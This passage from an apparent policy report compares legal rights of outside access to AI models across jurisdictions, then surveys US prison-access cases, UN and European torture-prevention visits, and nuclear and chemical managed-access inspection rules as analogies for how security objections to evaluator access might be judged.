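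### Who can demand access, and who decides

Independent researchers without a mandate have the weakest legal position everywhere. Here and in the table, "mandate" means an appointment by a public authority or an agreement with the developer. EU law lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent provision for AI models.

| Jurisdiction or route | Right of access | Security exception | Who decides a dispute |
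|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | The Commission and its appointed experts can demand it, up to employee level | No listed ground for refusal; access must suit the purpose, and experts must protect secrets | The Commission; the Court of Justice reviews fines |
| EU: code of practice | Signatories must engage qualified evaluators but choose them | Security measures and background checks, but no exemption from evaluation on security grounds | The developer at first; the AI Office reviews its report |
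| Illinois: SB 315, audits from 2028 | The auditor whom the developer hires can see all reasonably necessary materials | Reasonable security protocols; redactions in the published report | The developer at first; a court if the attorney general sues |
| California: SB 53 | None for evaluators | Redactions in published documents | The developer at first; a court if the attorney general sues |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None for evaluators | None needed to refuse them | The developer |
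| US: White House Accord | None; signatories promise to use an external auditor | Companies can set their own terms | Nobody with power to enforce it |
| UK: AI Security Institute | None; voluntary arrangements | Any reason the developer accepts, including a request from Washington | The developer, or governments by negotiation |
| US: litigation | Parties to a case can demand relevant records | The judge can limit who sees them | The judge |
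| Independent researchers without a mandate | None in any of these jurisdictions | The developer can refuse without giving a reason | The developer |

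## How United States courts have judged limits on access to prisons and detention centres

Most outsiders have no legal right to examine an AI model, so a judge would seldom have to decide whether a developer's security reasons for refusing access were good enough. Since the 1970s, however, American courts have often ruled on whether officials may keep journalists, law students, relatives and members of Congress out of prisons and detention centres because of the risks of admitting them.

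Judges in these cases usually defer to officials, accepting their judgement unless someone shows that it is unreasonable. How much they defer depends a good deal on whether the law gives anyone a right to the access, and less on how dangerous the visitors are.

### Press interviews and the San Quentin deaths

Until August 1971, journalists could interview almost any California prisoner they asked for. The state then banned interviews with prisoners whom journalists requested by name. Four prisoners and three journalists challenged the ban, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Pell v. Procunier* (1974). Under the ban, journalists could still visit the prisons, including the maximum-security sections, talk to prisoners they happened to meet, and interview others whom officials picked at random.

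Officials in *Pell* offered considerable evidence of past harm, though people often cite the case as if they had offered none. Under the old, liberal interview policy, reporters had concentrated on a few prisoners, who became "public figures" inside the prison and often caused severe disciplinary problems. One of them urged non-cooperation with prison rules, and the press attention he received encouraged others to copy him. On 21 August 1971, three staff members and two prisoners died during an escape attempt at San Quentin. Officials saw the deaths as the climax of disciplinary problems that the interview policy had partly caused, and they adopted the ban two days later.

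This was evidence that access had done harm, but not that a visitor had misused it. The Court mentioned no journalist who had smuggled anything in or broken a rule. It relied on the officials' belief that the interviews had contributed to the deaths, and did not examine whether they had. The ban was adopted within two days of the disaster, so it may reflect pressure to act as much as a considered view of the cause.

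The prisoners argued that the ban violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. Six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that prisoners keep only those free-speech rights that are compatible with the purposes of a prison, including its internal security. These prisoners could still write to journalists, or send them messages through the relatives, friends, clergy and lawyers who visited. Given these alternatives, judges should ordinarily defer to prison officials unless there was substantial evidence that the officials had "exaggerated their response" to the danger. The ban also had to apply regardless of what a prisoner was likely to say.

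The prisoners objected that letters are of little use to someone who cannot write well. Stewart replied that nobody had shown that these four had this problem, and two of them were published writers. He added that a prisoner who struggled to write could ask others for help.

The journalists lost by five votes to four, for a different reason. They wanted officials to show that a particular interview might create a clear and present danger before refusing it. The majority held that the Constitution gives journalists no greater right to enter prisons than the public has, and members of the public could not enter and choose a prisoner to interview. The strength of the security evidence therefore hardly mattered to the journalists' claim. Justice William Douglas, dissenting with two others, accepted that officials could limit visits in particular circumstances, but he thought that order and discipline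 could not justify banning every interview with a named prisoner, whatever the subject.

On the same day, the Supreme Court decided *Saxbe v. Washington Post Co.* (1974), about a similar ban on press interviews with specific prisoners in federal prisons. The newspaper had asked in March 1972 to interview prisoners in Pennsylvania and Connecticut, and officials had refused. Both lower courts sided with the newspaper, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, before the Supreme Court reversed them. The Federal Bureau of Prisons feared that interviews would turn some prisoners into "big wheels" with too much influence over the rest. The majority saw no need to weigh this fear against the interests of the press, because the ban held journalists to the same rule as everyone except a prisoner's lawyers, clergy, relatives and friends.

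Justice Lewis Powell suggested in dissent that the Bureau could limit how often any one prisoner gave interviews and refuse interviews with prisoners under disciplinary sanctions. Those limits would have dealt with most of the notoriety problem while allowing most interviews. The Bureau had recently begun to allow interviews in minimum-security prisons, so it could evidently tell greater risks from smaller ones. But under the majority's reasoning, it did not have to show that a narrower rule would fail.

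### The closed building at Santa Rita

In *Pell*, Stewart had stressed that California was not trying to hide conditions in its prisons. That was much less clear in *Houchins v. KQED* (1978). KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, had reported a suicide in one building of the Santa Rita jail and a psychiatrist's claim that conditions there were making his patients ill. It asked to inspect and photograph the building, and Sheriff Thomas Houchins refused. After KQED sued, he announced monthly public tours for 25 people. The tours left out that building, visitors could not bring cameras or tape recorders, and staff generally kept the prisoners out of sight.

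The sheriff predicted that press visits would invade prisoners' privacy, create "jail celebrities" and disrupt the jail's work. KQED answered with evidence that other prisons and jails in the area admitted reporters with cameras. The trial judge found that a more flexible policy was desirable and attainable, and ordered the sheriff to let journalists in at reasonable times.

The Supreme Court reversed that order by four votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for himself and two others, said that neither the press nor the public has a constitutional right to enter a jail. He said journalists could learn about conditions from letters, former prisoners, lawyers and public officials, and that legislatures should decide whether to open jails further. Stewart cast the fourth vote because the trial judge's order gave reporters access to areas and interviews that the public did not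 have. He did think reporters on the public tours should be able to use cameras and recorders, since the tours were otherwise of little use for their work.

*Houchins* is a harsher precedent for outsiders than *Pell*. The sheriff had closed the building that KQED had reason to investigate, and neighbouring institutions had handled similar visits. KQED still lost, because most of the voting justices did not recognise the right of access it claimed.

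### Law students and paralegals

Outsiders did much better in *Procunier v. Martinez*, decided in April 1974, two months before *Pell*. California let lawyers send licensed private investigators to interview prisoners on their behalf, but not law students or paralegals. Many of the prisons were remote, so a lawyer who had to make every journey in person might decline to represent a prisoner who could not pay for the travelling time.

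The Court struck down the restriction because it burdened prisoners' right of access to the courts. The justices accepted that prisons do not have to adopt every measure that would help prisoners sue, and that officials' expertise deserves respect. But the ban was absolute, applying even to students who posed no plausible threat and prisoners who were not dangerous. Officials had not shown that screening and monitoring these visitors would be an undue burden. They had also been willing to admit students from law-school legal aid programmes while refusing those who worked for practising lawyers, which made it hard to argue that students as such were dangerous.

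The Court let the visitors in because excluding them interfered with something the prisoners were entitled to. The visitors' own rights did not decide the case, and would not decide *Pell* later. The Court also expected officials to consider screening people before excluding a whole class of them, a considerably stricter demand than it made of the ban on press interviews.

*Martinez* also concerned letters. California's rules let staff censor mail in which prisoners "unduly complain", among other things. Officials said this helped to prevent riots, but could not explain how a complaint in an outgoing letter would start one. The Court required censorship to serve a substantial interest, such as security, and to go no further than necessary. But it said officials needed some latitude to anticipate trouble and did not have to show with certainty that a particular letter would cause harm. The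 justices later confined this stricter test to outgoing mail.

### The four *Turner* factors

By the 1980s, judges were applying different tests to letters, visits and meetings. In *Turner v. Safley* (1987), the Supreme Court adopted a single test for most constitutional claims by prisoners. Under this test, a rule is valid if it is reasonably related to a legitimate interest in running the prison. The Court declined to apply a stricter test, partly because that would make it harder for officials to anticipate security problems and try new solutions.

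The test has four factors. A judge asks whether the rule is rationally connected to a legitimate, neutral aim, and whether prisoners have other ways to exercise the right. The judge also considers how accommodating the right would affect guards, other prisoners and the prison's resources, and whether the rule has an easy alternative.

*Turner* concerned two Missouri prison rules. The Court upheld the first, which stopped most prisoners from writing to friends in other prisons. It struck down the second, which required prisoners to get a superintendent's permission to marry. Permission was given only for compelling reasons, in practice usually a pregnancy or a birth.

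| Factor | Letters between prisons: rule upheld | Marriage: rule struck down |
|---|---|---|
| Rational connection | Prisoners could use letters to plan escapes, arrange assaults and keep gangs in touch | Officials feared violent "love triangles", but these could form without a marriage |
| Other ways to exercise the right | Prisoners could write to most other people | Almost none for prisoners without a compelling reason |
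| Effect of accommodation | More danger to staff and prisoners in several institutions | Little, apart from arranging the ceremony |
| Easy alternatives | Staff could not read every letter and might miss coded messages | Allow marriages unless a warden finds a threat to security, as federal prisons did |

The fourth factor largely defines an "exaggerated response", which is a rule that goes well beyond what the danger calls for. A prisoner can show that a rule is exaggerated by pointing to an alternative that fully protects the right with very little loss of security. Officials do not have to test and rule out every alternative before they act. In the marriage case, their past practice also counted against them, because they had routinely let male prisoners marry before the rule and reported no particular trouble from it.

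Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented from the ruling on letters, thought the test too easy to satisfy. He argued that a warden with enough imagination could always think of a plausible danger, and a deferential judge could always find a logical connection between that danger and the rule. The marriage ruling shows he was not entirely right, but officials lost that case because the danger they described had almost nothing to do with the rule. A challenger who faces a plausible prediction of danger and cannot offer an easy alternative has little chance under *Turner*.

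### Who has to prove what

The Court stated the burden of proof most plainly in *Overton v. Bazzetta* (2003), where it said that a prisoner challenging a rule must prove it invalid. As Michigan's prison population grew in the early 1990s, so did the number of visitors, and officials said it was becoming harder to keep order in the visiting rooms and stop drug smuggling. Officials limited visits by children to a prisoner's own children, stepchildren, grandchildren and siblings, and barred most former prisoners from visiting. Prisoners who had broken drug or alcohol rules twice could receive visits only from lawyers and clergy for at least two years.

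An appeals court struck these rules down, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored them. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, applied the *Turner* factors. He treated the link between excluding former prisoners and preventing crime as self-evident, and did not ask how many former prisoners had smuggled anything. The prisoners complained that letters and short, expensive telephone calls were poor substitutes for visits. Kennedy answered that alternatives need only be available, not ideal. He left open the possibility of a different result if officials made the ban on visits permanent in practice or applied it arbitrarily to a particular prisoner.

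Michigan had at least experienced a general problem with visits, but in *Beard v. Banks* (2006) the officials' case depended more on professional opinion. Pennsylvania kept about 40 of its most difficult prisoners in a special unit. Those at the stricter of its two levels could not have newspapers, magazines or personal photographs. The main justification, which a deputy superintendent gave in a written statement and under questioning, was that prisoners would behave better if they could earn these things back. An appeals court had wanted more evidence that the deprivation would work.

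The Supreme Court thought this asked too much of prison officials. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four justices, said that a judge deciding whether a case should go to trial must read disputed facts in the prisoner's favour, but must defer to officials on matters of professional judgement unless the prisoner has evidence to contradict them. Ronald Banks, who brought the case, had offered no expert or other evidence to contradict the deputy superintendent. Breyer also said that officials must show more than a formal logical connection between a rule and its aim, so a prisoner with good contrary evidence might succeed.

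Stevens objected that the incentive theory would justify taking away almost anything, since prisoners will work to regain whatever they miss. This is a strong objection. The prisoners also had no other way to read a newspaper while they stayed at the stricter level. Breyer accepted this but did not think it decisive, because they could leave that level by behaving well.

*Overton* and *Beard* make it fairly clear that officials may act on a prediction under the *Turner* test, but neither case shows whether the prediction was right. The Court deferred largely because it thought officials knew more about prisons than judges do, and the prisoners did not provide the evidence that might have changed its mind. Much of that evidence would normally be in the officials' files.

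### A half-inch beard

In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), officials had to prove their security claim, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. Arkansas barred its prisoners from growing beards, except for quarter-inch beards on prisoners with skin conditions. Gregory Holt, a Muslim, asked to grow a half-inch beard for religious reasons. He relied on a federal law, the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act of 2000. Once a prisoner shows that a rule substantially burdens his religious practice, the Act requires officials to prove that the rule is the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling interest.

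The officials said that a prisoner could hide blades, needles or phone SIM cards in a beard, or shave it off to disguise himself. Their witnesses believed that a half-inch beard could hide such items, but could name no case of this in Arkansas or elsewhere. A magistrate judge who saw Holt's beard called the idea of hiding things in it almost preposterous, but still recommended ruling against him out of deference to the officials. Two higher courts also sided with the prison.

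Justice Samuel Alito's opinion for the Supreme Court compared the rule with the prison's other practices. Prisoners could grow hair on their heads, where there was more room to hide things, and guards could search a beard as they already searched hair and clothing. The prison could photograph each man with and without his beard. Most state prison systems and the federal one allowed beards of this length, so Arkansas needed to offer persuasive reasons for differing, and it offered none.

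Holt lost in the lower courts, which deferred to the officials, and won in the Supreme Court, which held the officials to the burden that the statute put on them. The beard and the testimony were the same throughout. A short beard is arguably an easy case, and officials might still win under the same statute if the danger were greater. But the lower courts' rulings show that even a very weak security claim can succeed if the judge defers enough.

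The Act does not require officials to wait until someone misuses a freedom before restricting it. Arkansas could probably have won without pointing to any past incident if it had explained why searches would not work and why its prisons differed from others. This standard is close to the weaker demand that critics make of AI developers, which is to give a specific reason that someone else can check.

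### Congressional visits to immigration detention

Members of Congress have something closer to a right of entry. According to JURIST's *Federal judge again blocks limits on lawmakers' ICE detention facility visits* (2026), officials repeatedly turned lawmakers away from immigration detention facilities in 2018, and Congress responded by adding a condition to the laws that fund the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2025) sets out the text, now called Section 527. It bars DHS from using the money to stop members of Congress who are conducting oversight from entering a facility where it detains or houses immigrants, or to make temporary changes there that alter what visitors see. DHS can ask congressional staff for 24 hours' notice, but the section does not require members to give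 any.

In June 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that runs these facilities, began requiring members of Congress to give seven days' notice of visits. Only the Secretary of Homeland Security could shorten the period. ICE had also stated in published guidance that its field offices were not detention facilities and so fell outside Section 527, although its rules let those offices hold people for up to 12 hours, or longer in exceptional circumstances. Twelve House Democrats, led by Joe Neguse of Colorado, sued in July after officials refused them entry.

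The government gave several reasons for the notice rule, including one unrelated to security. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues guidance for lawmakers visiting ICE facilities*, the department wanted to prevent interference with the President's constitutional authority over executive departments. Kristi Noem, then the Secretary, also wrote that notice would protect members of Congress, their staff, detainees and ICE employees. She also complained of "circus-like publicity stunts" that created chaos.

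Judge Jia Cobb suspended the Department of Homeland Security's rule requiring members of Congress to give a week's notice before visiting immigration detention centres in December 2025, because she concluded that it probably violated Section 527. Roll Call's *Judge halts DHS policy on oversight visits to ICE detention facilities* (2025) reports that she said Congress had barred detention centres from changing what a visiting member sees, as well as from refusing entry. A week's warning would give staff ample time to make such changes.

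Three weeks later, on 8 January 2026, Noem reissued the requirement but told ICE to enforce it only with money from a separate law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, to which Section 527 does not apply. Within days, DHS kept three members out of a facility near Minneapolis, shortly after an ICE agent had shot a woman, Renee Good, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. Cobb at first declined to intervene because her earlier order did not cover the new policy, as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Denies Lawmaker Bid to Block Revived ICE Visit Limits* (2026) explains. After the members updated their case, she temporarily blocked the policy in February and suspended it on 2 March.

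The March ruling depended largely on how DHS had funded the policy. Cobb reasoned that DHS appeared to have used restricted money to create and enforce it after all, Bloomberg Government's *ICE Must Allow Lawmaker Surprise Visits at Detention Centers* (2026) reports. On safety, she wrote that the government had "not cited any concrete examples" of problems caused by unannounced visits, according to Vail Daily's *ICE appeals ruling granting Neguse and other members of Congress unannounced access*.

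### One incident and several years of visits

The government appealed and asked for a stay to keep the notice rule in force in the meantime. Three D.C. Circuit judges refused in *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2026). Their joint order of 8 May said only that the government had not met the requirements for a stay. Judge Neomi Rao wrote a separate opinion, for herself alone, that examines the security evidence closely.

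The government had cited a single security incident, in which the mayor of Newark was in the secured area of an ICE facility without permission and Representative LaMonica McIver allegedly obstructed his arrest. Rao found no explanation of how a lack of notice had led to this. The mayor was not a member of Congress, so Section 527 did not stop ICE from refusing him entry.

An ICE official had also said that any unannounced visit was "highly disruptive", because staff had to screen visitors and escort them between locked units. Rao did not doubt the official's honesty. But visitors need screening and escorts whether or not they give notice, and the official had not explained what a week's notice would change. She called the official's concerns "generalized worries" that did not amount to irreparable harm without supporting evidence.

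The members described numerous visits they had made since 2019 with less than seven days' notice and without incident. The government replied that they had an incentive to behave well during the lawsuit. Rao answered that they would have the same incentive during the appeal. That incentive also does not explain the incident-free visits before the members sued in July 2025. A clean record is weak evidence when few people have had access, but these visits had gone on for years under the conditions the government now called dangerous.

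In both this case and *Pell*, officials linked one serious incident to a policy on visitors. The Supreme Court accepted the link in 1974, while Rao rejected it in 2026. California's officials had a somewhat stronger argument because they could describe a pattern of disciplinary trouble before the deaths at San Quentin. The burden also differed, since the challengers in *Pell* needed substantial evidence that officials had overreacted, while the government in 2026 was seeking emergency relief and had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without it.

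Rao nevertheless called her decision a close one. She said that courts must review claims of security risk deferentially, and she invited the government to return with better evidence. She also thought the government was very likely to win the appeal for a reason unrelated to security. In her view, individual members of Congress lack standing (the right to bring the case) because oversight is a power of Congress as a whole, and a member who cannot exercise it has suffered no personal injury.

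In June, the government asked the appeal court to dismiss the case on that ground (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asks Appeals Court To Toss ICE Facility Access Case*). The court scheduled argument for 3 November 2026, and *Neguse v. ICE* (The Dispute Index, 2026), last updated on 15 November, lists no decision. Cobb's order remains in force unless the appeal court overturns it. In May, ICE stated on its website that members of Congress could visit its offices, hold rooms and detention centres without notice (Law & Crime, *Trump-appointed judge schools DOJ on how to stop surprise visits*).

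Judges can also order access for people who hold no office that entitles them to enter. At a detention centre in Adelanto, California, where a judge had twice called for better conditions, a court required ICE to admit independent monitors and give them electronic records. Kim (2026), in *Feds Again Turn To 9th Circ. In Fight Over ICE Facility*, reports that the government said in October it would appeal. Like the law students in *Martinez*, the monitors could enter because of a claim that belonged to the people inside, in this case a lawsuit about how ICE treated detainees.

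### One refusal under different rules

Suppose university researchers ask to interview named prisoners in a high-security unit. The superintendent refuses because the researchers might carry messages for a gang, although no researcher is known to have done so.

If the researchers sue in their own name, they will probably lose under *Pell* and *Houchins*. The public cannot enter the unit and choose whom to talk to, so the judge may never need to decide whether the fear about messages is realistic.

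The prisoners would have a better claim, but under *Turner* they would have to show that the refusal was unreasonable. A fear of gang messages is plausible, and letters to the researchers would count as an alternative, even if a poor one. The prisoners' best argument would be that the superintendent had ignored an easy precaution, such as having a guard watch the interviews through a window. It would also help them if he already admitted other visitors who could carry messages just as well. If he had cut off letters and telephone calls as well, his case would be weaker, though *Beard* suggests that he could still win.

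A statute like the one in *Holt* would probably reverse the result. The superintendent would have to prove that nothing less than exclusion would work, and explain why other prisons had been able to admit researchers. He could still rely on a prediction, but he would have to defend it against the experience of those prisons.

If a law entitled the researchers to enter without notice, as Section 527 is meant to do for members of Congress, the judge would start with what that law allowed. A general fear about messages would not justify an exception that the legislature had left out. The researchers would still need a court willing to hear their case, and a law that the prison could not avoid by paying its guards from a different budget.

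## How international monitors and human rights courts treat refused visits

In most of the American prison cases, the outsiders had no clear right to enter, so officials seldom had to justify their fears in detail. Under several international treaties, governments agree to admit inspectors to prisons, nuclear sites or chemical plants, and a government that wants to keep them out needs a reason the treaty recognises. European and British judges have also required prison and immigration officials to justify turning journalists away.

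All of these rules let a government act on a prediction that an inspector will misuse a visit, but usually only by delaying the visit or changing its terms.

### What a state may object to

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture is a body of independent experts who visit places of detention. Countries accept its visits by ratifying the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2006). The members choose which places to enter and whom to interview, and can talk to detainees without witnesses. Under Article 14(2), a state's objection has to pass every part of a test:

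- It must concern a particular place of detention, so a state cannot close its whole prison system to the visitors.
- The grounds must be "urgent and compelling".
- They must relate to national defence, public safety, natural disaster or serious disorder in the place itself.
- They must prevent the visit only temporarily.
- A declared state of emergency is not a sufficient reason by itself.

These grounds concern conditions in the country or the prison, not how visitors behave. If a state distrusts an outside expert accompanying the members, it can oppose that person, but the subcommittee then proposes someone else and the visit still takes place.

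The *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (Council of Europe, 1987) set up a similar committee for Europe. Under Article 9, a government may "make representations" against the time or place of a visit in exceptional circumstances. It can cite national defence, public safety or serious disorder, as under the UN treaty, but also a detainee's medical condition or an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. The two sides must then immediately discuss how the committee can do its work promptly, for example by moving a detainee somewhere the committee can meet him. Until the visit takes place, the government must supply information about anyone the committee wanted to see. Advocates of secured access for AI evaluators want security objections handled in a similar way, by negotiating how the access can take place.

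A prison governor could probably describe most worries as matters of "public safety". The UN treaty limits this ground for objecting to a visit by requiring the danger to be urgent and temporary, while the European treaty relies on the discussions that follow an objection. Neither treaty names a judge to decide whether a disputed objection meets the test.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 have a comparable rule for wartime. Delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross may visit prisoners of war under Article 126 of the Third Convention, and detained civilians under Article 143 of the Fourth. The detaining power can prohibit visits only for reasons of imperative military necessity, and only as an exceptional and temporary measure. It must also approve the delegates. There is one ground for refusal instead of four or five, but an army in battle is usually the only party able to tell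 whether it applies. These articles cover wars between states. In a civil war, the Red Cross can only offer its services, and either side may decline.

### Ukraine's security service

The UN's torture prevention subcommittee began a visit to Ukraine on 19 May 2016, planning to finish on 26 May. RFE/RL's *UN Torture Group Suspends Ukraine Visit Over Obstructions* reports that the team stopped a day early because Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had refused to let it into several places. The team had heard serious allegations that the SBU was holding people there and might have tortured them. The subcommittee called the refusal a breach of Ukraine's treaty obligations, according to Refworld's *Citing obstruction, UN torture prevention panel suspends Ukraine visit* (2016).

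According to the Human Rights House Foundation, Ukrainian officials gave two explanations. Vasyl Hrytsak, the head of the SBU, said his service held no detainees at its premises in Mariupol and Kramatorsk. Another official, Sevastyanova, said the SBU had turned the team away because it included a Russian citizen.

Hrytsak's explanation is not among the grounds in Article 14(2), and the visitors had come to check whether it was true. If the buildings held no detainees, a short visit would have helped to confirm it. The worry about a Russian citizen is easier to understand, since Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed forces in its east, but it applied to only one person. If that person was an accompanying expert, Ukraine could have asked for a replacement under the Protocol and admitted everyone else.

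Talks with the government started almost at once, and the subcommittee returned from 5 to 9 September. This time it entered SBU facilities, as it announced in *UN torture prevention body concludes Ukraine visit* (2016). The suspension had worked, but it took more than three months, which would have given the SBU plenty of time to move anyone it might have been holding secretly in May.

### Two Australian states

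Australia ratified the Protocol in December 2017, and the subcommittee's first visit there was to run from 16 to 27 October 2022. *Visit to Australia undertaken from 16 to 23 October 2022* (UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, 2023) reports that Queensland kept the delegation out of its closed psychiatric and forensic units, and New South Wales kept it out of every place of detention except the federal immigration centres. Other places admitted the visitors only after long delays, and Australia's list of facilities lacked correct addresses and numbers of detainees. The subcommittee suspended the visit on 23 October.

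The next day, the New South Wales minister for corrections, Geoff Lee, had to explain himself to a state parliamentary committee. The transcript, *Examination of proposed expenditure for the portfolio area Corrections* (NSW Legislative Council, 2022), records that he put security first, meaning the safety of staff and prisoners and the "good order" of 36 facilities. He also said the state had not yet agreed with the federal government on operations and funding, and would not be "dictated to by an unelected body".

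Security and good order resemble the treaty's "public safety" and "serious disorder", but Lee described no disorder at any particular prison and nothing urgent. The refusal was also open-ended, because it would last until two governments agreed about money and procedures. His department's secretary traced it to a letter of February 2020. However, The New Daily's *New South Wales approved a UN jail visit before backflipping* (2022) reports that the state had agreed to this visit and withdrew its agreement while the delegation was on its way. The state is unlikely to have approved the visit if it saw a serious danger in it.

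The committee had just spent part of the hearing on phones and drugs that visitors smuggle into prisons. When the acting chair asked Lee what his concerns were, Lee did not suggest that UN inspectors might smuggle in either.

Lee's better argument was that New South Wales already had independent watchdogs, including an Inspector of Custodial Services. That inspector had reported that the old part of Goulburn prison was inadequate, but the head of the prison service agreed at the hearing that nearly 400 people were still living there, in conditions below the state's own standards. Domestic inspection had found the problem but not yet solved it. Having a domestic inspector also does not excuse a state from admitting international ones, because the Protocol requires both national and international visits.

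Queensland had a different reason. According to the *Comments of Australia on the recommendations and observations addressed to it* (Australian Government, 2024), state law at the time did not allow the subcommittee to enter the closed units. Queensland instead offered interviews with staff, and information about patients if the patients and their guardians consented. The subcommittee did not take up the offer.

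The alternatives would have respected patients' privacy, and they were better than nothing. But the visitors wanted to check the staff's conduct, and a nurse's record of restraining a patient cannot replace a private conversation with that patient. A legal bar is also not one of the grounds in Article 14(2), and a country generally cannot use its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty.

In November the subcommittee gave Australia until 31 January 2023 to assure it of unrestricted access. Australia did not do so, and the subcommittee ended the visit in February. Queensland changed its law that June, so the next delegation should be able to enter the units. But more than seven years after ratification, the Australian NPM, a network of domestic monitoring bodies, noted that Queensland, Victoria and New South Wales had still not nominated the monitors that the Protocol requires.

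The subcommittee's report covers only what the delegation saw before it left, including the routine use of handcuffs and shackles, even on children. The subcommittee warns readers not to take the absence of comment on a place as either a good or a bad opinion of it.

### Journalists in Britain, Switzerland and Hungary

Two men serving life sentences for murder in Britain, Ian Simms and Michael O'Brien, said they were innocent and wanted journalists to investigate their cases. Prison policy allowed journalists to visit only if they promised not to publish what they heard. In *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Simms* (1999), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government could not lawfully apply this as a blanket rule.

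The government argued that interviews would threaten order and discipline. Lord Steyn accepted that prisoners lose much of their freedom of speech, and that officials could refuse interviews on many subjects. But a prisoner who alleged a wrongful conviction needed someone to test his story through close questioning, which was very hard to do by letter. Steyn thought prisons could manage such interviews if the prisoner and the journalist had first set out the case in correspondence. He declined to follow the American ruling in *Pell* because it deferred to prison officials more readily than English law allowed. The court would expect a stronger justification the more seriously a rule interfered with a basic right.

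Later that year, the Court of Appeal quashed O'Brien's conviction, while Simms's stood. Nobody could have predicted these outcomes from the security risk of an interview alone.

The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar approach under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and pass on information. If officials interfere with a journalist's reporting, the government must show that their reasons were relevant and sufficient and that the restriction was proportionate. Unlike the reporters in *Pell*, journalists before this court can rely on a right of their own, so the judges examine the security claim itself.

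*Schweizerische Radio- und Fernsehgesellschaft SRG v. Switzerland* (2012) concerned a Swiss broadcaster's 2004 request to film a prison interview with a woman serving a sentence for murder, who had agreed to take part. The prison refused, citing order, security and equal treatment of prisoners, and the Swiss courts upheld the decision. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that there might have been good reasons for refusing, such as protecting the fair trial of another person the programme would discuss. But it found that the Swiss authorities had not explained how a crew filming one willing prisoner would disturb order or security, or properly examined the broadcaster's account of how it would film. Swiss judges had also suggested that a recording without pictures would do, but the European court said that journalists, not judges, should choose their reporting methods.

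*Szurovecz v. Hungary* (2019) concerned a reporter who wanted to interview and photograph asylum seekers at a reception centre in Debrecen. The immigration office refused in order to protect the residents' privacy and safety. The concern was serious, because people who have fled persecution may be in danger if their photographs appear in the press. But the reporter had offered to photograph only people who consented, and the office had not explained why this would fail or considered admitting him on other terms. The government said he could talk to residents outside the centre or rely on other organisations' reports. The European Court of Human Rights answered that neither could replace seeing the conditions for himself. The Hungarian courts had not weighed the refusal, because they had held that they could not review it.

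All three authorities lost because they treated a general danger as enough reason to refuse, without asking whether the particular visit, on the terms the journalist proposed, would cause it. None lost because it could not cite a past incident. Delay is a serious weakness of going to court, however. The Swiss broadcaster won eight years after its request, long after the programme was topical.

### Managed access to nuclear and chemical sites

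Prison visitors seldom see anything that would help them build a weapon, but arms inspectors may. Arms control treaties therefore specify how to protect secrets during an inspection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not secretly using nuclear material for weapons. Countries can give it wider access by accepting an Additional Protocol, based on a model text from 1997. An inspection under this protocol normally proceeds as follows:

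1. The agency gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and the activities it plans. Inspectors already at a nuclear site may need to give only two hours' notice to see another part of it.
2. If the agency is asking about an inconsistency in the country's declarations, the country can usually explain it first.
3. The country may request managed access under Article 7. It can do so to keep information useful for making nuclear weapons from spreading, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets.
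4. The two sides agree on arrangements, such as a route through the building that avoids a sensitive process.
5. The inspectors carry out their work. The arrangements may not stop them from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

The last step makes the country's right to secrecy depend on the purpose of the inspection. The country may cover a control panel if the inspectors can answer their question without seeing it, but not if the panel is the only evidence.

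Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The suspected country cannot refuse, although the Executive Council of the convention's inspection body can vote by a three-quarters majority to stop a frivolous or abusive request. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border, and must let them inside the agreed perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. While they wait for access, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

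| | IAEA Additional Protocol, Article 7 | Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What the country may protect | Information useful for making nuclear weapons, safety, physical security, commercial secrets | Sensitive installations, and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons |
| How it may do so | By arrangement with the agency; the article lists no particular measures | Remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit sample tests to the presence of relevant chemicals, have inspectors pick a sample of buildings, or exceptionally admit only individual inspectors to some areas |
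| What it must offer instead | At some locations away from nuclear sites, samples from nearby or other means of answering the question | Every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion |
| What it may not prevent | Work necessary for credible assurance | The inspection; it may not use secrecy to hide a violation |

Suppose inspectors suspect that a military building contains a chemical weapons laboratory, but the host says it contains a secret radar. The host may cover the radar and switch off the screens, but it must then show in some other way that the covered object is not laboratory equipment. It could lift part of the cover, let an inspector look in from the doorway, or allow a surface sample that the team tests only for relevant chemicals. The inspectors learn whether there is evidence of a weapons laboratory and very little about the radar.

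Letting inspectors choose a sample of buildings also protects secrets, but it makes their findings less certain. If a site has 20 similar buildings and one contains a laboratory, inspectors who choose five at random have a 25% chance of entering it. If four buildings contain laboratories, the chance of entering at least one rises to about 72%. The method is therefore much better at detecting a large programme than a small one.

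No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Practice inspections have tested the rules, but not against a government determined to cheat. The IAEA has used its protocol far more often, so its record is better evidence of what happens in a real dispute.

### Two locations in Iran

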